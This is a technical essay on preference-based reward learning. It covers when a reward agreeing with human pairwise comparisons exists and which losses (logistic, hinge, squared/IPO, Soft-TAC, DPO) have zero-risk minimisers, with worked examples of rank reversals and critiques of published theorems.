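Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where people seem not to compare clips by the sum of their rewards, although this is the usual assumption. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

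Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by their regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. When each action has only one possible outcome, regret is the best return available at the start of the clip, minus the sum of the rewards collected during the clip and the best return available at its end. A clip in which every decision is the best possible has a regret of zero.

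They tested this on a delivery game played on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants first learned the rewards as amounts of money, including a gain of $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Since the rewards were known, they could compute the sum of rewards and the regret for every clip. Regret predicted held-out answers better than the sum did, but neither predicted them well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for the sum, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The two models therefore gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively.

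Without discounting, an aligned reward can still exist if people compare clips by regret. Regret is a sum over steps of the loss each step causes compared with the best action. A Markov reward equal to minus that loss orders clips exactly as regret does, so apart from ties it agrees with every answer. When outcomes are certain, this reward is the original one plus the change in the best available return, a case of potential-based shaping. A reward with zero risk therefore need not be the reward that people had in mind.

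If people judge clips in certain other ways, no step reward can agree with all their comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy, in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), model people as adding up the rewards in a clip and then adding the value they assign to its final state. Suppose a vehicle moves back and forth between a square near the goal and one further away. In one clip it starts near the goal, moves away and returns. In the other it starts further away, moves closer and goes back. Both clips contain the same two steps in opposite order, so every undiscounted step reward gives them the same total. A person who follows this model prefers the first clip, because it ends nearer the goal.

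How people judge also depends on how researchers ask. In a similar delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one model or the other without changing the rewards they had learned.

| What the researchers did | Shift towards the sum | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the sum or regret of each clip | significant | significant |
| Taught people to compute it | significant | significant |
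| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | significant | none |
| Changed the wording of the question | significant | small, not significant |

The groups were small, with about 40 people each when the numbers were displayed and 9 or 10 each otherwise. The question reworded to favour the sum asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the one reworded to favour regret asked which reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to favour yet another model significantly moved answers towards regret instead. If wording and training change people's answers, the pair alone does not determine the label. Data that mix several sets of instructions may then contain both labels for the same pair, which is enough to make the population aligned set empty.

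### The model must be able to represent the reward

Even if a suitable step reward exists, the class of functions used in training may not contain it. Statisticians call the assumption that it does realisability. Muslimani and colleagues make an assumption of this kind about the sample (their Assumption 1) and note that such assumptions are common in the theory of preference learning. The expected risk can be zero only if the class contains a member of the population aligned set.

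For example, someone compares cars that drive at constant speeds between 0 and 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. This person prefers every legal speed to every illegal one, faster to slower within the limit, and slower to faster above it. A reward of v for a legal speed v and −v for an illegal speed v agrees with all of these preferences.

A reward proportional to speed cannot agree with every comparison, because it needs a positive weight to rank 40 above 20 and a negative weight to rank 40 above 60. A neural network can represent more functions, but the usual kinds are continuous, and the matching reward has to drop suddenly at 50. A car at 51 must score below a car at 5, while a car at 50 must score above both. A continuous function that rises all the way to 50 still has a high value just above 50, so it ranks some illegal speeds above some legal ones. These errors have positive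 probability when the speeds are independent uniform draws.

A very small network can get close to zero expected risk. Let the score be v up to the limit and 50 − K(v − 50) above it, for some large number K. This score makes mistakes only when one of the speeds is less than 50/K above the limit, so the expected risk approaches zero as K grows, but no network of this kind reaches it. In a finite sample, there is almost surely a gap between 50 and the slowest illegal speed, so a large enough K fits every comparison and Assumption 1 holds.

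Muslimani and colleagues labelled 1,429 pairs of drives from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, always preferring the shorter lap time. The reward was a weighted sum of features, and only the weight on progress along the track was free to change. The trained rewards misordered some of the pairs. A weight that fits every pair may still exist, since training on a loss can miss an aligned reward. But Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences may be impossible for a model to fit because the features leave out relevant context. For example, if raters take a wet road into account but the recorded trajectories do not include the weather, the same recorded pair can receive either label, and a larger network will not help.

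## Which preference losses have a global minimiser with zero risk?

Even when some reward agrees with every comparison, a preference loss may have no zero-risk minimiser. The usual preference losses are never negative, so their average over a population is zero only if the loss is zero with probability one. Whether a zero-risk minimiser exists therefore depends on which margins give a loss of exactly zero. From here on, suppose the population aligned set contains a reward r, and the class of candidate rewards also contains every positive multiple of r.

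### Scaling up an aligned reward

A reward has zero 0-1 risk exactly when it is in the population aligned set. Since r is in this set, the 0-1 loss has a zero-risk minimiser here, unlike in the safety and speed example.

Four smooth losses are positive at every margin m:

- logistic: log(1 + exp(−m))
- exponential: exp(−m)
- sigmoid: 1 / (1 + exp(m))
- tanh: 1 − tanh(m)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at m = 0. No reward has zero risk under any of these losses, but the infimum is zero. Multiplying r by c multiplies every margin by c, so as c grows, the loss tends to zero on almost every comparison. At positive margins, none of the four losses exceeds its value at m = 0, so the few comparisons whose margins are still small add little to the average, and the risk of c × r tends to zero. Knox and colleagues rely on this when they fit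 a probabilistic preference model to noiseless synthetic labels. The model can never give these labels probability 1, but scaling up the reward brings the probability closer to 1.

If the class limits the size of rewards, even the infimum of the logistic risk is positive. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, assume that the reward gaps between responses are bounded. With a bound of 5, the logistic loss on each comparison is at least log(1 + exp(−5)), or about 0.0067.

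The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), reaches zero only at margins of 1 or more. The ramp loss is a capped version that falls in a straight line from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat on either side. Under both losses, a reward has zero risk exactly when its margin is at least 1 with probability one. As with the minimum gap ε earlier, a large enough multiple of r has zero risk if the margins of r all exceed some positive number, as they must when there are finitely many possible pairs. This includes language models with a cap on the length of prompts and responses, although the multiple may need to be enormous.

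Without a cap, the hinge loss can lack a zero-risk minimiser even for text. Suppose there is one answer of each length, every pair has positive probability, and raters always prefer the longer answer, except that they prefer one particular correct answer to all the others. Zero hinge risk requires the reward to rise by at least 1 with each increase in length among the other answers, so it grows without bound. The correct answer would have to score higher than all of them, which no real number can do. The 0-1 loss still has a zero-risk minimiser, such as the reward that gives the n-th answer 1 − 1/n and the correct one 1.

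### Two random numbers, the larger preferred

If two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and people always prefer the larger, then the reward c × (the number) is aligned for every positive c. Its margin is c times the distance d between the two numbers. The probability density of d is 2(1 − d), so small distances are more common than large ones.

For the logistic loss, the expected risk is the integral of 2(1 − d) log(1 + exp(−cd)) from 0 to 1. When c is large, only small d matter, so the factor 1 − d is close to 1. Substituting t = cd gives approximately

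(2/c) × ∫₀^∞ log(1 + exp(−t)) dt = (2/c) × π²/12 ≈ 1.645/c.

The hinge loss is zero once d reaches 1/c, so for c ≥ 1 its risk is exactly

∫₀^(1/c) 2(1 − d)(1 − cd) dd = 1/c − 1/(3c²).

| c | 0-1 risk | Logistic risk | Hinge risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0163 | 0.00997 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00164 | 0.0010 |

No reward has zero hinge risk, although one of some other shape might do better. To prove this for any reward, we divide the real line into the intervals [k, k + 1), one for each integer k. There are only countably many intervals, so the reward of a random number falls in at least one of them with positive probability p. The rewards of two independent draws both fall in that interval with probability p². When they do, they differ by less than 1, so the margin is below 1 and the hinge loss is positive. The hinge risk is therefore positive. The same argument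 applies to the ramp loss.

The obstacle is the fixed margin of 1, which the reward must reach even for numbers that barely differ. *Mind the Gap* makes a related criticism, that fixed margins force a model to separate responses that mean the same thing, and proposes a margin that grows with the difference in meaning. If the required margin here is the distance d, the hinge loss becomes max(0, d − m), and every reward with c ≥ 1 has zero risk.

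### A fixed target gap

Some methods penalise margins for being too large as well as too small. With a target of 1, the squared loss is (m − 1)², which is zero only at m = 1.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss of this kind in identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. IPO pushes the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses towards 1/(2τ), where τ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

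Three options are enough to make zero risk impossible. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, zero risk requires all three reward gaps to equal 1, but the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so it would be 2. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a function of pairs is a difference of scores exactly when its values add up to zero around every triangle. Here the targets add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the three pairs are equally likely, the best gaps are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, and the risk is 1/9. For the random numbers above, the best reward function of any form is twice the number, and its risk is 1/3.

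In both cases, the squared loss has a minimiser that orders every pair correctly, but its risk is above zero. In other cases the minimiser misorders a pair. Suppose that people rank W above X, X above Y and Y above Z, and that they make 16 comparisons: five of W against X, five of X against Y, five of W against Z, and one of Y against Z. On their own, the first three kinds would put X and Z one unit below W and Y two units below W, so Z would be above Y. The single comparison of Y against Z is not enough to reverse this. The least-squares solution puts Y 0.25 units below Z, although the people's ranking is consistent.

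Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a version of the IPO loss has a minimiser with zero loss. In that version, the target for a pair is the difference between the rates at which each response beats a random one, so the targets for A over B and B over C add up to the target for A over C. Training uses individual labels instead, which changes the loss by a constant that does not depend on the model. The minimiser stays the same, but its loss need no longer be zero. It can still be zero when the comparisons form no chains, for example if each prompt has only one pair of responses. A reward of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other then matches every target.

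| Loss | Infimum of the risk | Does a reward reach it? | Which rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 | yes | exactly the population aligned set |
| Logistic, exponential, sigmoid, tanh | 0 | no | none |
| Hinge, ramp | 0 | only if some reward in the class has margins bounded away from zero | those with a margin of at least 1 with probability one |
| Squared, target gap 1 | usually positive; 1/9 for A over B over C | yes, if there are finitely many options and each can have any score | the least-squares fit, which may misorder pairs |

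### Soft-TAC and its Theorem 1

Muslimani and colleagues designed Soft-TAC as a smooth substitute for their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which jumps whenever a pair changes order. For a single comparison the loss is

1 − y × tanh(α × return difference) = 1 − tanh(αm).

The positive number α controls how sharply the loss changes around a margin of zero. Since 1 − tanh(z) = 2 / (1 + exp(2z)), Soft-TAC is twice a sigmoid loss, which Ghosh and colleagues had already studied for noisy labels. At any finite α the loss is positive everywhere, so no reward brings it to zero.

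Their Theorem 1 applies when the sample contains no wrong labels and the class contains at least one reward in the empirical aligned set. Under these conditions, "as α → ∞", a reward is a global minimiser of the Soft-TAC loss if and only if it belongs to the empirical aligned set.

The proof fixes a reward and lets α grow. If the margin m on a comparison is positive, αm goes to infinity, tanh(αm) goes to 1 and the loss goes to 0. An aligned reward has a positive margin on all N comparisons, so its limiting loss is 0. No reward can have a lower loss, which proves one direction.

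For the other direction, suppose a minimiser is not aligned. Muslimani and colleagues conclude that it has a negative margin m on some comparison. On that comparison, tanh(αm) goes to −1 and the loss goes to 2, so the average loss is at least 2/N. An aligned reward achieves 0, so the unaligned reward cannot be a minimiser.

However, a reward that is not aligned may tie a pair. The margin m is then zero, so tanh(αm) is 0 and the loss on that pair is 1 for every α. The average loss is therefore at least 1/N, which is still positive, and the contradiction follows as before. The theorem is therefore correct, and the limiting loss is 0 for a correctly ordered pair, 1 for a tie and 2 for a misordered pair.

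Ties are a bigger problem for their Proposition 1, that Soft-TAC recovers the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in the limit. The proof assumes that the reward orders every pair either correctly or incorrectly. In the earlier example, with two correctly ordered pairs and one tied only by the reward, the coefficient is 0.82 but the average of tanh(αm) tends to 2/3, so the proposition holds only for rewards without ties.

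#### What the limit assumes

Theorem 1 describes the minimisers of the limiting loss, whereas training fixes a finite α and then minimises the loss. If rewards can have any scale, the loss has no minimiser at any finite α, and the choice of α hardly matters because doubling α has the same effect on the loss as doubling the reward. If the scale is restricted, a minimiser may exist at each α, but it may not be aligned.

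Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, with a weight vector (w₁, w₂) of length 1, and two comparisons give feature differences (preferred trajectory minus rejected) of (10, 1) and (−1, 1). The margins are then 10w₁ + w₂ and w₂ − w₁. Weights of (0, 1) make both margins equal to 1, so an aligned reward exists.

| α | Weights that minimise the loss | Margin on the first pair | Margin on the second pair |
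|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0.39) | 9.6 | −0.54 |
| 10 | (0.01, 1.00) | 1.1 | 0.99 |

At α = 0.1, the minimiser misorders the second pair. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a large margin on one pair lowers the loss much more than a slightly negative margin on the other raises it. The minimiser has an average loss of 0.65, while every aligned reward of length 1 has a loss above 0.67. At α = 10, the loss is nearly flat beyond a margin of about 0.3, so enlarging a margin past that point barely lowers the loss. The minimiser stops misordering the second pair at an α of about 0.18.

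For a finite sample and weights of length 1, a large enough α always works. Let δ be the smallest margin of some aligned reward of length 1. Its average loss is at most 1 − tanh(αδ), whereas a reward that is not aligned has an average loss of at least 1/N, because it misorders or ties some pair. Every minimiser is therefore aligned once

α > log(2N − 1) / (2δ).

In the example, N = 2 and δ = 1, so any α above 0.55 is safe. With δ = 0.01 and 1,429 comparisons, as in the Gran Turismo lap-time data, the formula requires an α of about 400. In an infinite population whose margins come arbitrarily close to zero, δ is zero and the argument gives no safe value of α.

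Muslimani and colleagues take the same limit in their noise-tolerance proof, where the expected risk of a fixed aligned reward reaches zero only as α goes to infinity.

### When the logistic loss has a minimiser

The logistic loss has minimisers only when people's answers conflict. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that its expected risk is a constant plus an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from people's actual choice probabilities. The constant reflects the randomness of the answers and is zero only if every answer is certain. In that case, the divergence is zero only if the reward also predicts every answer with certainty, which requires an infinite reward gap between the two options in each pair. For a single pair, the best gap is the log-odds, log(q/(1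 − q)), where q is the share of answers that favour the first option. This gap is 0.405 when q is 60%, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%.

Pukdee and colleagues also consider comparisons in which a "good" generator produces the preferred response and a "bad" one independently produces the rejected one. The matching score is the logarithm of a response's probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one. This score is infinite if the bad generator never produces the response. So if the two generators have no responses in common, an aligned reward can match the data perfectly, but the logistic loss has no minimiser.

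With finitely many options, each free to have any score, the exact condition is the one given earlier for players in a sport. However the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have been preferred to one in the other at least once. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) attributes this condition to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford Jr. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Zermelo, and stresses that comparisons linking all the options are not enough.

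*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Ford's condition using a graph with an arrow from one option to another if the first has ever beaten the second. The condition holds when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. The minimiser is then unique up to a constant added to all scores. The condition also applies to a finite population if an arrow means that one option beats another with positive probability.

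Butler and Whelan distinguish three cases, which arise in logistic regression generally. The table gives an example of each, with three equally likely pairs.

| Case | Example | Infimum of the logistic risk | Is there a minimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | A always beats B and C, and B always beats C | 0 | no |
| Quasi-complete separation | A beats B 60% of the time, and C always loses | 0.224 | no |
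| Overlap | A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 69% | 0.654 | yes |

Complete separation means that an aligned reward exists. Under overlap, a minimiser exists but its risk is positive, because the answers are uncertain. In this example, the scores that minimise the risk differ by 0.405 between A and B, and by the same amount between B and C.

In the mixed case, the risk is positive and still has no minimiser. The best gap between A and B is again 0.405, and those comparisons contribute 0.673/3 = 0.224 to the risk. The comparisons with C add a positive amount at every finite score, but this amount shrinks as C's score falls. The total risk is 0.228 with C five units below B and 0.2244 with C ten units below B. Lowering C's score therefore always reduces the risk, despite the uncertainty between A and B.

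Butler and Whelan give a procedure for such data. If a chain of wins leads from one option to another but not back, the fitted probability that the first beats the second is 1. If chains lead both ways, it is strictly between 0 and 1. An analyst can therefore set aside the comparisons with a fitted probability of 1 and estimate the remaining strengths as usual. In the example, this leaves only the comparisons between A and B.

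### What training does when there is no minimiser

Training always stops at some finite reward. When the logistic loss has no minimiser, that reward depends on how long training runs, the optimiser and any penalty for large values.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the consequences for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons with the logistic loss and without a separate reward model. DPO has a coefficient τ that is meant to keep the model near its starting point. But if people always prefer one response to another, the optimal gap between their rewards is infinite and the optimal probability of the rejected response is zero, whatever the value of τ. A small sample can easily be unanimous by chance, even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent answers all favour it with probability 0.51.

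One experiment used three options and one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps of the optimiser Adam, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every τ tested. IPO stayed near its starting point when τ was large. With two options, a certain preference, an even starting point and τ = 1, the IPO optimum gives the preferred option a probability of 62%, while DPO pushes it towards 100%.

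Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may be safer here because it does not reach the optimum. Developers usually regularise it, which keeps the gaps between its rewards finite, so the later penalty for moving away from the starting policy still has an effect. The paper's proof that DPO and training with a separate reward model lead to the same policy excludes infinite rewards by assuming that a minimiser exists.

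For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if some choice of weights fits a finite sample perfectly, gradient descent with a small, fixed step size makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges to the one that makes the smallest margin in the sample as large as possible for weights of a given length. A comparison with a large margin m has a gradient roughly proportional to exp(−m), so as the weights grow, the comparisons with the smallest margins account for almost all of the gradient and determine its direction.

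After t steps, the smallest margin is roughly log t, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to it. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, much faster than the error in the direction, which shrinks as 1/log t. The direction can therefore still be noticeably wrong when the loss is already tiny.

For the two comparisons in the Soft-TAC example, the first step of gradient descent on the logistic loss from zero weights points along (10, 1) + (−1, 1) = (9, 2), which misorders the second pair. The direction with the largest margin is (0, 1), which orders both pairs correctly. Stopping too early therefore gives a reward that contradicts one of the labels, even though longer training would have fixed it. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a limit on how far the parameters can move, much like the limit on the length of the weights in the Soft-TAC example.

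The risk falls more slowly for the population of random numbers than for a finite sample that the reward can fit, because the population's margins have no positive lower bound. If training follows the gradient of the expected logistic risk in very small steps, c grows at a rate of about 1.645/c², so it grows roughly as the cube root of the training time. Reducing the risk tenfold takes about a thousand times as much training for the population, compared with about ten times as much for the finite sample.

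The result on the largest margin also depends on the optimiser. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends it to large constant step sizes, under which the loss may not fall steadily, but warns that the extension may not hold for other losses. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam change the direction of the weights, and both Muslimani and colleagues and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam. Penalising the squared length of the weights gives the logistic loss a minimiser, but its risk is positive and its direction generally differs from the largest-margin direction.

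When no weight can agree with all the labels, training with the logistic loss may settle on a modest weight even when training with Soft-TAC does not. In the Gran Turismo experiment, the logistic loss led to a weight of 0.5 on progress along the track, and Soft-TAC led to 7.0. Muslimani and colleagues explain that, under the logistic loss, large gradients from the misordered pairs cancelled those from the correctly ordered pairs. Under Soft-TAC, the gradient almost vanishes on badly misordered pairs, so the correctly ordered pairs kept increasing the weight.

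## Does a low logistic loss mean that the reward orders pairs correctly?

If the logistic risk is close to zero, the reward orders almost all pairs correctly. But when people disagree, no reward has a risk close to zero, and even the reward with the lowest possible risk can rank a pair against the majority.

### What a risk near zero guarantees

When a reward misorders or ties a pair, the margin m is at most zero, so exp(−m) is at least 1 and the logistic loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Each error therefore costs at least 0.69, and pairs in the right order also cost something. Averaging over the population gives

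0-1 risk ≤ (logistic risk) / log 2.

The share of comparisons that a reward gets wrong is at most its logistic risk divided by log(2), so a reward with a risk of 0.01 is wrong on at most about 1.4% of them. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, likewise scale the logistic loss so that it is never below the 0-1 loss. The bound assumes nothing about the reward or the population, so it also holds for a finite sample. If the average loss on N comparisons is below log(2)/N, the reward orders all of them correctly. For the 1,429 lap-time comparisons from Gran Turismo 7, that threshold is about 0.0005.

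The converse is false, because a reward that orders every pair correctly, but by tiny margins, has a logistic risk of about 0.69. A reward with a lower logistic risk than another can also misorder more pairs. Suppose one reward orders 99% of pairs correctly by huge margins and has a margin of −100 on the rest. Its logistic risk is about 1.0, whereas a reward that misorders every pair by 0.01 has a risk of 0.70.

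The inequality is also weak when people disagree. If answers split 70 to 30 on every pair, the lowest possible logistic risk is 0.61. The inequality then guarantees only that the reward contradicts at most 88% of the answers, although the best reward contradicts just 30%. In the delivery game of Knox and colleagues, the better of the two models had a held-out loss of 0.57, which gives a bound of 82%.

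### Classification calibration

When the lowest possible risk is well above zero, a more useful quantity is the excess risk, which is how far a reward's risk lies above the lowest possible one. Bartlett and colleagues study how the excess risks of two losses are related. Consider a classifier that gives a pair the score s and predicts that the first option wins if s is positive. If a share η of the answers favour the first option, the expected loss on this pair is

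η L(s) + (1 − η) L(−s).

The loss L is classification-calibrated if, whenever η is not one half, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign cannot get as close to the lowest expected loss as other scores can. For η = 0.7, the best score under the logistic loss is 0.85, with an expected loss of 0.611. The best score at or below zero is zero itself, with an expected loss of 0.693. A similar gap exists for every other η except one half, so the logistic loss is calibrated. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, cite a result from Bartlett and colleagues that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and slopes downwards there. The slope at zero is −1/2 for the logistic loss and −1 for the hinge and exponential losses.

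Under a calibrated loss, a small excess risk forces a small excess 0-1 risk. For the logistic loss, the general formula of Bartlett and colleagues implies

excess 0-1 risk ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

So a classifier whose logistic risk is within 0.0002 of the lowest possible value makes at most two percentage points more errors than necessary.

The excess risk in this result is the amount above the lowest risk that any function of pairs can reach. Bartlett and colleagues allow all measurable functions, so the score of one pair does not restrict the score of another. A reward model does impose restrictions, because it gives each response one number and scores a pair by the difference. With three responses there are three pairs but only two independent differences, because the difference between the first and third is the sum of the other two, as with the squared loss earlier. The inequality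 still holds for a reward model, but it guarantees little if no reward comes near the lowest risk for pairs.

### Three responses in the wrong order

Suppose the three pairs are equally frequent, and A beats B in 51% of answers, A beats C in 51%, and B beats C in 99%. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority. But the reward with the lowest logistic risk gives B a score of 0, A −0.69 and C −1.47, so it ranks B above A.

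| Pair | Share of answers | Best score if pairs were free | Gap under the best reward | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 0.04 | −0.69 | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 0.04 | 0.78 | 69% |
| B over C | 99% | 4.60 | 1.47 | 81% |

We can check this by counting wins. If we raise A's score slightly, the logistic risk changes in proportion to A's predicted number of wins minus the actual number. At the minimum, the two numbers must therefore be equal for every response. If each pair meets once, A wins 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 times on average, and the reward predicts 0.33 + 0.69 = 1.02. B wins 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48 times on average, and the reward predicts 0.67 + 0.81 = 1.48. For C, both totals are 0.50. The risk is convex in the scores, so a reward that matches all three totals minimises it, and it is the only minimiser up to an added constant.

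The reversal happens because the answers imply a large gap in reward between B and C but almost none between A and C. The loss is lowest when C is well below B and closer to A, which leaves A below B. Misordering A and B adds little to the loss because people are almost evenly split on that pair.

The minimiser has a logistic risk of 0.580. Every reward that ranks A at least as high as B has a risk of 0.606 or more, so better optimisation makes the reversal more certain. More data and a larger network do not help, because the example already uses the expected risk and lets each response have any score. If each pair could have its own score, the risk could fall to 0.481. Every reward therefore has an excess logistic risk of at least 0.099, so the square-root inequality at best limits the excess 0-1 risk to 0.45.

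The loss of accuracy is small here, with a 0-1 risk of 0.337 compared with 0.330 for the order A, B, C. But the minimiser can also reverse larger majorities. A response's predicted number of wins rises with its score, so when all pairs are equally frequent, the minimiser ranks responses by their total wins, much as a points-based voting rule does. If A beats both rivals in 65% of answers, it has 1.30 wins, while B has 0.35 + 0.99 = 1.34 and still comes first. The 0-1 risk is then 0.337, compared with 0.237 for the order A, B, C.

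This reversal cannot happen if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The odds would then multiply, so with A beating B at 51 to 49 and B beating C at 99 to 1, A would have to beat C about 99% of the time. The best score difference for A and C would be the sum of the best differences for the other two pairs, so a reward could match all of them.

### An earlier result from search ranking

Researchers on search engines encountered this problem before anyone trained language models on preferences. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) studies losses that, like the logistic loss, apply a convex function to each difference in scores and sum the results. It proves that all such losses can fail even in populations that look easy.

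The paper's condition for an easy, or "low-noise", population is based on net weights. The net weight of one item over another is the share of all comparisons in which the first beats the second, minus the share in which it loses to the second. If item 1 is preferred to item 2 and item 2 to item 3, the net weight of 1 over 3 must be at least the sum of the net weights of 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. The example with A, B and C is far from meeting this condition, because A barely beats C.

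One of their proofs uses comparison frequencies that do meet the condition. In 25% of comparisons, people choose between items 1 and 2, and they always prefer item 1. In 1%, they choose between items 2 and 3, and they always prefer item 2. In the remaining 74%, they choose between items 1 and 3, and they prefer item 1 in 50 out of 74 cases. The net weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.26, so the condition holds, and every majority supports the order 1, 2, 3. The logistic minimiser gives the items scores of 0, −3.26 and −0.79, which puts item 2 last even though nobody prefers item 3 to item 2.

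Duchi and colleagues also show that requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences does not solve the problem. A perfect convex replacement for the pairwise 0-1 loss is also unlikely to exist, because finding the scores with the lowest pairwise 0-1 risk is NP-hard in general. No efficient method exists for this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They propose a linear loss with a penalty on large scores, which works when the order by net wins agrees with every majority. This loss also puts B first in the example with A, B and C. In their 2013 paper, they combine many people's answers to a query before fitting scores, and prove that suitable losses then lead to the right ranking.

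### A theorem that seems to rule out reversals

According to a theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, minimising any classification-calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward, meaning that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. For a finite set of responses, the theorem assumes that every pair has positive probability and that a majority prefers one response to another exactly when the first has a higher true reward.

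The three-response example satisfies these assumptions. True rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C agree with every majority, and every pair of different responses occurs. The theorem also requires comparisons of a response with itself, but we can add these without moving the minimiser, because their return difference is always zero. The logistic loss is calibrated and has a minimiser here, but that minimiser ranks B above A, so the theorem is false as stated.

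The proof misapplies the result of Bartlett and colleagues. That result concerns functions whose risk approaches the lowest value for freely chosen pair scores, which is 0.481 in the example. The proof applies it to rewards whose risk approaches the lowest value for rewards of single responses, which is 0.580. The argument works if the two values are equal. For the logistic loss, they are equal under the Bradley-Terry model. The paper uses this model in its introduction to reward modelling, but the theorem assumes only that majorities agree with the true reward.

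The weaker assumption is enough for some losses. The sigmoid loss tends to 0 at large positive margins and to 1 at large negative ones. Multiplying the rewards 3, 2 and 1 by a growing constant therefore brings the sigmoid risk in the example towards 0.33, the lowest value that even free scores allow. Any reward that puts B level with A or above it has a sigmoid risk of at least 0.333. The ramp risk can equal 0.33, but only when the order is right. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for the two losses that the paper uses to train language models, though for the sigmoid loss the order becomes right as the risk approaches its infimum.

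A low risk does not guarantee correct ordering for the unhinged loss, 1 − m, which is also on the paper's list. This loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so it has a minimiser only if the scores are limited. With an upper and a lower limit, the minimiser ties A and B at the highest allowed score, because both win more often than they lose. The paper's experiment with images of handwritten digits may show the same effect. The labels follow a Bradley-Terry model in which larger digits tend to win, and the program clips rewards to between −20 and 20. If training with the unhinged loss gives the digits 5 to 9 the highest reward and 0 to 4 the lowest, the reward orders 25 of the 45 possible pairs of digits correctly. Guessing on the other 20 would bring the accuracy to 77.8%. The measured accuracy without added label noise was 77.7%, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for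 the sigmoid loss.

### Responses that no reward can tell apart by much

Even when everyone agrees, a reward can have nearly the lowest possible logistic risk and still order pairs badly. *Mind the Gap* proves this for classes of rewards that it calls equicontinuous. In such a class, for any small number ε, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every reward in the class. For example, if each response is a number and no reward has a slope steeper than 1, the scores of two responses 0.005 apart always differ by less than 0.01.

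The theorem assumes that the class contains the zero reward and that, for any single pair, some reward in the class gives the desired order. Suppose a formula gives an upper bound on the excess 0-1 risk in terms of the excess risk under a continuous, non-increasing loss. If the formula holds for every population and is continuous at zero, then by the theorem its bound is always at least 1. Such a bound is uninformative, because the 0-1 risk never exceeds 1.

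One pair is enough for the proof. Suppose the scores of two responses differ by less than 0.01 under every reward in the class, and people always prefer the second response. Some reward in the class orders them correctly, so the lowest 0-1 risk is 0. The zero reward ties them, which counts as an error, so its 0-1 risk is 1. Its logistic risk is log 2, or 0.6931, and every reward in the class has a logistic risk above log(1 + exp(−0.01)), or 0.6882. The zero reward is therefore within 0.005 of the best logistic risk. For pairs with smaller and smaller score differences, its excess logistic risk shrinks to zero while its excess 0-1 risk stays at 1.

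The opening inequality still holds here, but the zero reward's logistic risk of 0.69 is high enough for it to allow an error rate of 100%. The theorem is about rewards whose risk is close to the lowest in the class, and in this example even the lowest risk is high. In its abstract, the paper describes the result as showing that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave a high ranking error. This is correct for the excess loss, but if the loss itself goes to zero, the paper's later inequality between the two risks rules out a high ranking error.

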